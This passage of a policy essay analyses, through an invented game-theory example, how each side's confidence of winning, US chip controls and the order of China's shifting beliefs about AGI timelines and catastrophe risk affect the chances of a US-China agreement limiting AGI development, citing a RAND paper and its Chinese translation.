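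Each side's belief that it will win is a bigger obstacle to an agreement than the closeness of the race. If both governments in the example thought the contest was even, racing would be worth −7.5 to each and both would accept the deal. Something similar may have helped in 1972, when the Soviet Union had caught up in missiles and no longer had to worry that an agreement would make it permanently weaker. A rival that has caught up may be easier to reach an agreement with than one that still hopes to. By the same reasoning, American chip controls should make China more interested in a limit, because they make it less confident of winning, and the United States less interested, because they make it more confident.

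Ball's proposed exchange on capabilities and evaluations could reduce this kind of optimism by giving each government a better idea of where it stood. The safest starting point for the talks would be the shared danger. In the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) look for a goal that people on different sides of the AGI debate could accept. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese version of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University, highlighted its claim that both countries want to avoid "futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed". Such futures include domination by a rival and loss of control to a machine. The centre attributes the views to RAND alone, so the Chinese version is evidence that the argument interests Chinese scholars, but not that officials accept it.

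The order in which Chinese leaders change their minds could matter as much as whether they do. In the invented example, if China comes to expect AGI before it fears it, it goes through a stage when cheating would gain it 40 points. If China instead first raises its estimate of the chance of catastrophe to 20%, while still giving AGI only a 5% chance, it already wants the deal, and cheating would gain it 4 points. Once it also expects AGI, cheating becomes a loss. The second order is safer, and Chinese officials' statements so far fit it, since they have said much more about AI escaping human control than about when AGI will arrive.
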